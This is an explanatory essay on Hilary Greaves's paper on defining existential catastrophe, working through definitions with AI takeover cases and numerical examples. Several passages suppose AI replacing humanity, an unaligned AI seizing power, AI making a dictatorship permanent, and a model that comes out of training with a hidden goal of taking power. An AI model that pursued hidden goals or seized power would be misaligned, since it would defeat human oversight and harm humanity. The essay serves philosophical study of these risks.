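# Hilary Greaves's "Concepts of existential catastrophe" and AI takeover scenarios

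## What the paper asks, and why extinction is not enough

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event about as bad for the whole future as the early extinction of humanity, or worse. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Both terms are common in writing about nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence, but writers define them in different ways. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, surveys the definitions. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute issued it as a working paper in September 2023, and the philosophy journal *The Monist* published it in April 2024.

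Greaves wants to clarify "the menu of options" for defining existential catastrophe, and warns that the arguments for preferring one definition to another will often be "far from conclusive". The four options define an existential catastrophe as extinction, a loss of value as things actually turn out, a loss of expected value, or a loss of humanity's potential. Greaves favours the expected-value definition, but allows that reasonable people may choose differently as long as they make clear which definition they are using.

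Greaves discusses AI only briefly. She names it among the technologies that may create existential risk, considers it as a possible replacement for humans, and describes two dictatorships in which human rulers use AI to seize or keep power. A takeover by unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, comes up once, in a footnote about whether everyone with the same evidence must assign the same probabilities. "Friendly" AI appears in a list of events that might be as good as existential catastrophes are bad. Greaves does not test the definitions against a set of takeover scenarios, so most verdicts on AI takeover have to come from applying them to cases the paper does not discuss.

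### From the human species to Earth-originating life

Candidate Definition 1.1 is the simplest that Greaves considers. An event is an existential catastrophe if and only if "it is the extinction of the human species". Greaves starts here because human extinction would plausibly be a disaster even from an impartial point of view with no special concern for humans. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than members of most other species. They are also the only species whose intelligence has produced technologies that greatly raise population and living standards, and the only one with a realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe.

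One fault in defining existential catastrophe as extinction is that the definition covers extinction at any time. Extinction is certain eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy for life. If humanity lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions, so the definition needs the word "premature". Greaves gives no date after which extinction stops being premature, but this vagueness matters little for AI, since extinction in the next century or two would be premature on any reading.

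The other fault is the reference to a species. Humans might evolve until biologists would classify their descendants as something else, and nobody need regret that. Greaves extends the point to replacement by genetically enhanced "posthumans", by AI or by a competitor species that arose through mutation. None of these need be a catastrophe, from the impartial point of view, if the replacement has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. (Sentience here is the capacity for experiences that go well or badly for the one who has them.)

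On Greaves's Candidate Definition 1.2, an existential catastrophe is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The definition covers life originating on Earth, rather than only life on Earth, because people could leave an uninhabitable Earth and live equally well on other planets, and location has no moral importance in itself. Without any reference to Earth, the end of all Earth life would not count as an existential catastrophe if some unrelated alien civilisation survived. Elsewhere in the paper, Greaves uses "humanity" as shorthand for Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use the word about as broadly.

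### Replacement by AI

If AI systems take power and every human dies, that is an existential catastrophe under Definition 1.1, whatever happens next. Under Definition 1.2, whether it is one depends on what the AI systems are like.

If the AIs that replace humans are intelligent, sentient and flourishing, Definition 1.2 does not count the replacement as a catastrophe. AI built by humans originates on Earth, so life of the relevant kind continues, provided that "life" includes machines, as the paper's remarks on AI replacement imply. Greaves reaches the same verdict more cautiously, writing that such a replacement "need not be a catastrophe".

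If the AI systems are just as intelligent and sentient but miserable, Definition 1.2 still does not count the event, because it requires only that such life exist, not that it go well. Greaves does not discuss this variant, but a footnote to the passage on replacement fairly plainly implies that the event should count. According to the footnote, the more fundamental aim is that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. Vast numbers of suffering machines would defeat that aim at least as thoroughly as an empty planet would.

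The same footnote has an example in which the wording errs the other way. A non-sentient AI takes over, humanity goes extinct, and the AI then creates large numbers of high-welfare beings of some other kind. Read literally, Definition 1.2 counts this as an existential catastrophe because sentient, intelligent life from Earth has come to an early end. The new beings might restart it, but only if they are intelligent as well as sentient, and an AI could fill the future with contented creatures that aren't intelligent. Greaves holds that such a takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. This suggests that intelligence and sentience are stand-ins for a future with a lot of welfare. They indicate it well enough when humans or their descendants are in charge, but much less well with AI, which could have either property without the other, or both without a good life.

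Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, a paper for the same journal, disputes that flourishing AI would make up for the loss of humans. It defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this view, humanity ends when AI replaces humans, even if the machines can do everything that humans did, and it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct with no successor. Finneron-Burns acknowledges that it is difficult to explain why the bodies matter, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams to do so. Which species thinks and creates may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

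That reply does not refute Greaves, who asks how bad an event is impartially and from the start sets aside special concern for humans, including concern based on kinship. The disagreement is over whether to define catastrophe impartially. Doing so has consequences that many readers will find hard to accept. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than people, humans ought to engineer their own extinction to free resources for them. Definition 1.2 implies that doing this successfully would not be an existential catastrophe, though it does not imply that anyone should do it.

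### A new species after human extinction

Besides AI, another evolved species could succeed humanity. Vasco Grilo (2024), in a commentary also titled *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that human extinction would usually fail to meet Definition 1.2, because another intelligent, sentient species would probably evolve. Grilo disagrees here with *The case for strong longtermism*, an earlier paper by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, which describes the chances of humanity re-evolving as "miniscule".

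Grilo's example is a repeat of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Grilo assumes that the waiting time for a new intelligent species follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that one evolves is the same every year, however long the wait has been. The mean is 66 million years, roughly the time it took after the last impact. Impacts of the same size also occur every 66 million years on average, so half the time another one strikes before the new species appears, and Grilo doubles the mean to 132 million years to allow for this. The Earth is assumed to stay habitable for another billion years, so the chance that no intelligent species evolves in that time is e^(−1000/132), or 0.0513%, about 1 in 2,000. Grilo also expects the new species to be roughly as good as humans, so the extinction would be existential only if no such species evolved.

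The arithmetic is, if anything, too cautious. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so an impact that sends evolution back to the start does not lengthen the average wait, and without the doubling the chance of no successor falls to roughly 1 in 4 million. The problem is the figure of 66 million years, which rests on a single case. Any species able to look back at its own history will find that intelligence evolved in time, however unlikely that was. If the true mean is 1 billion years, the chance of no successor is 37%, and if it is 10 billion years, the chance is 90%.

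Some evidence points to longer waits. Snyder-Beattie and three co-authors (2020) modelled the timing of the evolutionary transitions that led to intelligence on Earth, and concluded that intelligent life is probably exceptionally rare in the universe. But their result covers a chain of transitions that began long before mammals, and an asteroid that spared small animals would leave most of that chain intact. The result weakens Grilo's estimate but doesn't show that a successor is unlikely. Grilo accepts that recovery is less likely if more of humanity's evolutionary relatives also die. The 0.05% figure deserves little trust, but human extinction and the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life are separate events, and the probability that the first leads to the second depends on the cause.

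By contrast, Grilo writes that if a malevolent AI caused human extinction, the chance of another intelligent and sentient species gaining control of the future would arguably be negligible, which makes such an extinction a clear existential risk. This doesn't depend on any guess about evolution because, unlike an asteroid, an AI that has taken power is still there afterwards and can stop a rival from arising. An indifferent AI that used the Earth's land and energy for its own projects would also block a successor. But an AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave the Earth in much the same position as an asteroid would.

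### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Even if Definition 1.2 handled every kind of successor correctly, it would leave out events that worry researchers as much as extinction does. Greaves gives three:

- All-out nuclear war or a global pandemic kills much of the population. The survivors live at subsistence level, in far smaller numbers, and advanced technological civilisation never returns.
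- Advanced technology lets an oppressive totalitarian regime take permanent control of the whole world, and most future people have very low welfare.
- Extreme climate change permanently and massively cuts the number of people that the Earth can support at any one time, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

In each case humanity survives, but the total welfare of future people falls enormously. An AI takeover that kept humans alive but powerless would also fall outside Definition 1.2, however badly they lived.

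One way to include such cases is to broaden the idea of extinction, as Finneron-Burns does by making flourishing part of what humanity is. Humanity has then ended if a handful of survivors can barely feed themselves, or if everyone lives a wretched life under a world dictatorship. This would probably cover the war and the dictatorship on the list, but not the climate case, where the smaller population might flourish and the loss is all the people who never live.

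Greaves instead uses extinction as a standard of comparison. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if it is at least nearly as bad as humanity's early extinction would be, even if humanity survives it. Some readers object that "existential" is an odd word for events that everyone might survive. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection but keeps the word for continuity with earlier writing.

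Applying the yardstick requires a measure of how much of the future an event destroys. Greaves takes the value of humanity's future to be the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This extinction baseline excludes anything that would happen regardless of humanity's fate, such as the pleasures of aliens whom nobody will ever meet, but it includes human effects on animals. Since nobody knows which future will happen, one can use the expected value, which is the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The yardstick also needs a threshold, α, for the fraction of this value that must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90% and adds that 50% would also be reasonable.

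For example, suppose there are two possible futures, a flourishing one worth 100 units and a stagnant one worth 20, and immediate extinction is worth 0. If flourishing has a probability of 80%, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. Then a war reduces the probability of flourishing to 10%, and the expected value drops to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. The loss is 56 out of 84, or two thirds, so the war is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

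The baseline matters because value has no natural zero. If we add 40 units to every outcome, including extinction, for wild animals that will live either way, the war still destroys 56 units of value. But that would be only 45% of the new total of 124, which is below even the lower threshold. Measuring from extinction removes the 40 units, so the loss is again two thirds of the total.

All of this assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves acknowledges how much disagreement there is about this. The assumption follows naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of an outcome, as far as welfare goes, is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less secure on person-affecting views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and on such views people who never exist lose nothing. On views that give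 very strong priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness, extinction may not be bad. Some writers also think humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would be good on balance, even if one simply adds up all welfare. But some philosophers who don't rely on sums of welfare also think extinction would be terrible.

Greaves adopts the assumption for simplicity and does not defend it against these critics. The critics still have a use for the wider concept, since many of them would presumably agree that a permanent totalitarian takeover is a catastrophe on the largest scale. But they cannot use the loss from extinction as the benchmark. Suppose that the future is worth 10 units less than extinction, because of what humans will do to animals. Extinction would then be a gain of 10 units, or a loss of −10. With α at 50%, any event with a loss greater than −5 units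 would count as an existential catastrophe, including an event that changes nothing, since its loss is 0. Anyone with such a view needs another benchmark, and the right one depends on why they think extinction would not be bad. For people concerned about harm to animals, Greaves suggests counting only the intrinsic value of human lives and asking how much of that value extinction would destroy.

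## Catastrophe as a loss of value, actual or expected

Under Greaves's Candidate Definition 3.1, an existential catastrophe is an event that "brings about the loss of a large fraction" of the value of humanity's future, measured from the extinction baseline. The definition is ex post, so it judges an event by its actual results, whatever anyone had reason to expect beforehand.

People living through an existential catastrophe can therefore never be sure that it is one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that uses AI to take over the world and looks very likely to last forever. Its subjects would naturally call the takeover an existential catastrophe, but if the regime collapsed after thirty years and civilisation recovered, they would have been wrong. This matters little for planning, because existential risk depends on probabilities even when the definition of existential catastrophe does not.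 If such a takeover would probably be permanent, making it less likely reduces existential risk.

Under Definition 3.1, helping somebody across a road would also be an existential catastrophe if it led, through a long chain of effects, to a permanent totalitarian regime a century later. This could happen because small acts affect who meets whom and when, and so which people are later born. Greaves calls this result "arguably a little strange" but possibly just correct. Calling the act a catastrophe wouldn't justify spending anything to stop people from helping others across roads, since nobody can foresee the connection and refusing to help is equally likely to end in disaster.

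Greaves rejects the idea that an event is an existential catastrophe only if the harm is part of the event itself, which she calls the intrinsicality requirement. Such a requirement would support the natural reply that the help caused a catastrophe without being one, because the harm was not part of the act. The Boxing Day tsunami would still count as a catastrophe, partly because the deaths are part of what we mean by "the tsunami". But the requirement would exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe. Most of what makes human extinction so bad is the loss of everything that would have come afterwards, and most of the harm of a permanent dictatorship falls on people born long after it seizes power. Greaves doubts the requirement even for ordinary disasters, since it seems fair to include the years of educational and economic damage after COVID-19 when judging how bad the pandemic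 was.

Another way to exclude the road-crossing is to tighten "brings about", so that an event counts only if it would still have led to the loss under slightly different conditions, or if the loss was predictable. But predictability already involves probabilities, and Greaves thinks it may be more natural at this point to define catastrophe by expected value.

### Expected value, and whose probabilities

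Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They wanted the definition to cover a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that the regime's arrival is an existential catastrophe, but odd to call the loss permanent if humanity does escape. Using expected value, we can classify the takeover without waiting to see whether humanity escapes. If the future was worth 100 units and the regime leaves a 1% chance of getting it back, the takeover reduces expected value by 99 units.

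If the chance of escape later disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a further existential catastrophe. It removes only 1 unit, but that is all that was left. Because their definition measures losses against what remains, an event can qualify even if it does far less damage than an earlier one.

Greaves's Candidate Definition 4.1 differs from theirs only in adding "of the future of humanity" after "expected value", which brings in the extinction baseline. She then points out that this wording doesn't specify which probabilities to use or what it means for an event to bring about a loss of expected value.

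The obvious reading, that expected value is high before the event and lower after it, fails if the probabilities depend on somebody's evidence. Extinction doesn't make anyone's outlook worse, because nobody is left to have one. A dictatorship that hid its permanence would leave its subjects reasonably hopeful forever. If they found out years later, expected value would fall then, not at the takeover. Using people's actual beliefs would be worse still because, as Greaves notes, a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone far more pessimistic about humanity's future.

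Greaves herself chooses evidential probability, which is how likely something is on a given body of evidence, whatever anyone believes. Evidence varies between people and over time, so an event is an existential catastrophe only relative to an evaluator and a time. She leaves open whether the evaluator is the speaker or, perhaps, humanity as a whole. She also allows that the same evidence might permit more than one set of probabilities, in which case "unaligned AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe" could be true on some permissible sets and false on others.

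### Conditioning and the secret lock-in

Instead of waiting for probabilities to change, one can take the evaluator's present probabilities and calculate what they become on the supposition that the event happens. Candidate Definition 4.2 does this by conditioning. An event C is an existential catastrophe, relative to an evaluator and a time, if and only if

E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|X)])

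- V is the value of each possible future, p is the evaluator's evidential probabilities at that time, and E[V, p] is the expected value they give.
- p(·|C) is what p becomes after conditioning on C. This means discarding every possible future in which C does not happen and scaling up the rest in proportion until they total 100%.
- X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, so the bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future.
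- α is the threshold, such as 90%.

The left-hand side is therefore the loss from C, and the right-hand side is the largest loss that does not count as a catastrophe.

Greaves tests the definition on a case called Secret lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Greaves asks whether it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity found out.

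Greaves gives no numbers, but a numerical example helps show what happens. Suppose that after the takeover, humanity thinks there is a 20% chance that the regime is locked in. The future is worth 0 if it is and 100 if it is not. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that compelling evidence of lock-in will come to light, and that such evidence is occasionally misleading.

| | Compelling evidence appears | No such evidence | Total |
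|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in (worth 0) | 9.9% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Not locked in (worth 100) | 0.1% | 79.9% | 80% |

Expected value is initially 80. Conditioning on the evidence leaves only the first column, where lock-in has a probability of 9.9 out of 10, or 99%, so expected value falls to 1. With α at 90%, any loss of more than 72 units counts as an existential catastrophe, so the discovery qualifies with a loss of 79. But the discovery harmed nobody, because the regime was just as permanent the day before.

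Commenters raised much the same problem in an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. One observed that learning that a comet was almost certain to hit the Earth would itself be a catastrophic event, to be avoided. Another inferred that people should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same objection to definitions that use subjective expected value, with the example of finding out that the universe is much smaller than we thought. This discovery would greatly lower our estimate of how good the future could be, even though the universe itself had not changed.

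Greaves thinks one could accept the odd verdict, because it need not lead to bad decisions. There is plausibly no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. In the table's example, if people look for evidence of lock-in and find none, the chance that the regime is not locked in rises from 80% to about 89%, and expected value rises to about 89. Before they look, they have a 10% chance of ending up with an expected value of 1 and a 90% chance of about 89. These average to 80, the expected value they already have, so they gain nothing by refusing to investigate. Still, Greaves would prefer to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe and not a catastrophe itself.

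### Imaging

Candidate Definition 4.3 gives that result. It keeps the inequality but replaces conditioning with counterfactual imaging, on both sides:

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here p_C is the result of imaging p on C. The basic idea comes from David Lewis. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarizes it, imaging moves the probability of every world where C does not happen to the closest world or worlds where it does. Greaves uses a version that divides this probability among those worlds according to the chance that each would come about if C happened. Conditioning would discard the probability of worlds where C does not happen, but imaging keeps it and leaves facts that C does not cause as they were.

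In the table, imaging on the evidence moves the 10.1% left within the top row and the 79.9% left within the bottom row. No probability moves between the rows, because finding evidence of lock-in does not cause lock-in. The probability of lock-in stays at 20% and expected value stays at 80, so the loss is zero and the discovery is not an existential catastrophe. Most of the probability is now on worlds where the evidence is misleading. It would be foolish to believe that after seeing the evidence, but imaging is used to work out what difference the evidence would make to the world, not what to believe.

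Greaves's version of imaging excludes backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from an effect back to its cause. This rules out the objection that if compelling evidence appeared, the regime would probably be locked in.

The distinction comes from a much older dispute about Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who can take either an opaque box alone or that box together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, conditioning on taking one box gives an expected $990,000, while conditioning on taking both gives $11,000. But the choice cannot change what is already in the box, so imaging gives the million the same probability under either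 choice, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Someone who would take one box can still use imaging to define existential catastrophe, because deciding what to call a catastrophe is different from deciding how to act, and people ordinarily call an event a catastrophe because of what it causes.

Imaging also handles Carlsmith's small-universe case, since learning the size of the universe does not shrink it. Bad news can still be an existential catastrophe under imaging, as it should be, if the news itself causes the loss. Suppose that evidence of lock-in would persuade the resistance to disband, and that without a resistance even a vulnerable regime would last forever. Imaging on the evidence then leaves an expected value of 0, so the discovery is an existential catastrophe.

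Carlsmith also worries about what people mean when they are unsure whether an event would be an existential catastrophe. If the definition depends on their own probabilities, they seem to be guessing about their own state of mind. Carlsmith suggests fixing a standard, such as what one would conclude after six months' thought. Greaves's evidential probabilities offer another answer, since a person can be unsure what the evidence supports. But this answer assumes that there is a fact about what the evidence supports, and that fact may be very hard to find for something as unfamiliar as AI takeover.

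### How to describe the event

Definition 4.3 gives an intuitive result for the discovery in Secret lock-in. Whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under this definition depends on how one describes the takeover. This point comes from applying the definition, not from Greaves's text.

Suppose that, before the takeover, people think it has a probability of 50% and that any takeover has a 20% chance of being locked in. The future is worth 0 if a takeover is locked in and 100 otherwise. The expected value is then 80 given a takeover and 90 overall. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" reduces the expected value from 90 to 80, a loss of 11%, which is far from either threshold. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over and is locked in" reduces it to 0. Both descriptions fit the same episode, but it counts as an existential catastrophe only under the second.

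The fuller description seems fair here, because the AI that entrenches the regime is in place when the regime takes power. But there has to be some limit on what a description can include. If it can include later results, then "helping someone across the road, which leads to a permanent dictatorship" also reduces expected value to 0, and the definition loses its advantage over Definition 3.1. Greaves says it is natural to use a fairly "thick" notion of an event, but she uses it to separate events from non-events, such as humanity never settling space. That notion doesn't determine how much of a regime's hidden machinery belongs to its takeover.

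Changing the evaluator can have the same effect as changing the description. The conspirators know in advance that their AI will make the regime permanent, so on their evidence the description "a dictatorship takes over" is enough to reduce expected value to 0.

### Old catastrophes

Any definition based on evidential probability has trouble with events that everyone already knows about. Greaves supposes that a permanent totalitarian lock-in occurred in 2010, that people have known of it ever since, and that someone in 2023 asks whether it was an existential catastrophe. Given the evidence in 2023, the lock-in has a probability of 100%, so conditioning or imaging on it changes nothing. No expected value is lost, so the lock-in seems not to count as an existential catastrophe.

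Greaves offers two replies. The first is that whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on the time of evaluation, so asking whether the lock-in *was* a catastrophe means asking about the probabilities before it happened. The second is that the philosophy of science has a parallel problem. On the Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability. Evidence that scientists already have cannot raise it any further, yet old evidence plainly does support theories. She expects that whatever solves that problem will solve this one too.

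Going back to earlier probabilities works for her example if people knew from the start what a lock-in was, but it works less well for Secret lock-in. On the public's evidence before the takeover, a takeover as such reduced expected value by only 10 units out of 90. To conclude in hindsight that it was an existential catastrophe, the public must either include lock-in in the description of the event or use what they have learned since. A reply in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* recommends the latter, judging past expected values in the light of present information. That seems closer to how people talk about history, but someone would have to specify which present information to use, because it cannot include the event itself.

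### Objective chances

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid making discoveries into catastrophes in a different way, by specifying objective probabilities. They don't commit themselves to a theory of what these are. Greaves develops the idea in Candidate Definition 4.4, on which an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time 1 and a later time 2 if and only if

E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₂] > α × (E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₁ₓ])

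Here p₁ and p₂ are the objective chances at the two times, and p₁ₓ is the result of imaging p₁ on immediate extinction. The definition can use a plain change over time because chances do not depend on anyone noticing. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery falls when the regime becomes permanent. The later discovery does not lower it further, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. The definition also handles old catastrophes, because what people learn later does not change what the chances were at two past dates.

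It is difficult to say which chances should determine expected value. Greaves looks to higher-level theories rather than fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 100%, expected value never changes and there are no existential catastrophes. In the everyday sense, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even in a deterministic universe, and President Kennedy could sensibly put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

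Chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences are all higher-level than fundamental physics, and they can assign different chances to the same event. Advanced AI would make this problem acute, though Greaves does not use it as an example. A model might come out of training with a hidden goal that will lead it to seize power. In a description that includes the model's internal workings, the chance of a takeover may be close to 100% as soon as training ends, so the catastrophe happens then. But the chance stays modest until the model acts if the description covers only governments, companies and the model's visible behaviour.

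Greaves thinks that one level of description might turn out to be privileged, or that "existential catastrophe" might be relative to a level. She slightly prefers evidential probabilities with imaging because they avoid this complication, but she says that readers who are more troubled by old catastrophes might reasonably choose chances.

Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* still counts the test as an existential risk, given what people knew at the time. This is compatible with Definition 4.4, since one can define catastrophe by chances and still judge the risk of one by evidence. But it does mean that judging risk requires evidential probabilities, whichever definition of catastrophe one adopts.

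### When the future is bad or finely balanced

If the future is worse than extinction, an event that changes nothing satisfies the inequalities in Definitions 4.2 to 4.4, and any test that uses the loss from extinction as its benchmark. Some large improvements also satisfy them. For example, if the expected value is −10 and α is 90%, the threshold is −9. An event that improves the future from −10 to −2 has a loss of −8, which is above the threshold, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction doesn't count, because its loss of −10 is below the threshold.

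The definition also works badly when the future is expected to be only slightly better than extinction. Suppose there is a 50.5% chance of a future worth 100 and a 49.5% chance of one worth −100, perhaps because vast numbers of beings suffer in it. The expected value is 1. An event that moves one percentage point of probability from the good future to the bad one reduces the expected value to −1. This loss of 2 units is more than twice the threshold of 0.9, so the event counts as an existential catastrophe although it has barely changed humanity's prospects. People who think that very good and very bad futures are about equally likely therefore also need a different benchmark, even if they think extinction would be slightly bad.

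## Loss of potential, permanence and how much must be lost

Most writers on existential risk define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to destroy, drastically and for good, that life's "potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't list extinction separately because it would also destroy that potential, and Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Neither definition specifies how to measure potential, so she considers three readings.

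### Three readings of potential

On the most literal reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense can fall but presumably never rise, because a future that was impossible yesterday cannot become possible today. An existential catastrophe is then an event that drastically and irreversibly lowers the value of the best possible future.

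Greaves objects that events may never make a good future strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. Counting only realistic possibilities would answer this objection, but it leads back towards expected value, because whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability.

Her other objection uses a case called Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. Suppose that the best possible future is worth 100 units and that the expected value of the future was 80 before the takeover. If the regime falls, expected value returns to 80, and if it never falls, the future is worth 0. The takeover therefore reduces expected value to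 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, a loss of 99%. But the best possible future is still worth 100, because the regime might fall and everything might then go perfectly, so on the literal reading humanity has lost no potential. Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe.

Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. Ord considers this definition in an endnote, but Greaves rejects it because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. Suppose the dictatorship would have a 90% chance of falling if all its subjects stopped obeying at once, but nobody dares to go first. The expected value of the future under humanity's best course of action might then fall from 100 before the takeover to 90 after it. On this definition, the takeover destroys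 only a tenth of humanity's potential, even though the regime will almost certainly last. The result is even stranger if "humanity" includes the dictators, since the best course of action would include their resigning.

A reading of potential that ignores how people will probably behave has some merit. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* distinguishes the destruction of humanity's potential from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well, and expected value does not separate the two. This may justify a separate term for wasted opportunities, but it is a poor reason to deny that a nearly unbreakable dictatorship is a catastrophe.

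The remaining reading equates potential with expected value. Greaves concludes that this is the best way to understand the word, which makes definitions based on potential equivalent to definitions based on expected value. She thinks it would be less confusing to refer to expected value directly.

### Why Ord leaves the term open

Ord deliberately does not specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that an existential catastrophe can leave "some remote chance of recovery". That wording is enough to classify the escape-hatch case correctly without a theory of probability. People can accept Ord's definition even if they doubt that the fate of civilisation has a meaningful probability, or reject expected value as a guide to decisions. Greaves can accommodate the second group, since she lets them substitute whatever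 measure of prospects they prefer. But Ord's wording is little help with intermediate cases, such as a regime with a 30% chance of falling.

The equivalence between potential and expected value also requires ignoring how well things *could* go, which is what many people take "potential" to mean. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares humanity's situation with the most optimistic future it could reach. This matters a lot if the likely future is far worse than the best one. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, but he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

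If those figures are exactly 80% and 10%, and the best future is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Suppose an event locks in a mediocre civilisation worth 5. Humanity has then lost 95% of the value of the best future, but only 37.5% of the expected value (3 units out of 8), which is below both of Greaves's suggested thresholds. Under her definition, this would not be an existential catastrophe. Ord would probably call it one, since he writes that merely locking in the current state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. The two approaches give the same answer for extinction and for dictatorships with little hope of escape, but can give different answers for permanent mediocrity.

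### When the escape succeeds

If the subjects of the escape-hatch dictatorship do overthrow it, expected value rises from 0.8 back to 80. Greaves describes this as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", a term she takes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who adapted J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. She defines it as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to, or greater than, the existing expected value of humanity's future. The escape qualifies because it adds 79.2 units, 99 times the 0.8 that remained. This description explains why people had reason to accept almost any sacrifice to avoid the takeover, even though it turned out much less badly than they feared.

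Possible past eucatastrophes include the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence and the industrial revolution. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that seeking future ones is a different strategy from preventing catastrophes, but Greaves shows that the two often coincide. Suppose some development has a 50% chance of happening, and the future is worth 100 if it happens and 5 if it does not. The expected value is 52.5. Learning that the development will happen raises the expected value by 47.5, and learning that it will not happen lowers it by the same amount, or about 90% of the total. Anything that makes the development more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases the chance of a eucatastrophe. The overlap disappears when the good outcome is already very likely. At a probability of 95%, the expected value is 95.25, so success adds only 4.75 while failure subtracts 90.25.

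### What "permanent" means

Greaves adds one more condition to her definition because of a case called Short-lived astronomical suffering. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates more people than are expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls as much as it would if humanity went extinct, so the event counts as an existential catastrophe under the definitions based on expected value.

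Greaves calls the case unrealistic. In the cases that worry people in practice, expected welfare is lower across the whole of humanity's future, and she suggests a condition of permanence to focus attention on those. Her preferred definition is that an existential catastrophe is any event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", where:

- the fraction is relative to the extinction baseline
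- the probabilities are evidential
- the event causes the loss if imaging those probabilities on the event produces it.

Requiring the loss to be permanent excludes the sadist's crime, which would be as bad as extinction even though it ends. A definition meant to include everything that bad should omit "permanent".

The word "permanent" also needs interpreting. Suppose the escape-hatch dictatorship falls after thirty years and humanity fully recovers. In the ordinary sense the loss was not permanent, so the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom seems to use this sense when he writes that a miserable remnant population on a ruined planet would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". But this reading makes the definition ex post again, like Definition 3.1.

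In a footnote about the sadist, Greaves distinguishes two other readings. On the first, a loss is permanent if it will always be true that the event removed a large fraction of the value of humanity's future from the 2020s onwards. The sadist's crime meets this condition, because nothing that happens after 2200 can undo the torture. The condition therefore cannot exclude the crime, or any other event that meets the rest of the definition.

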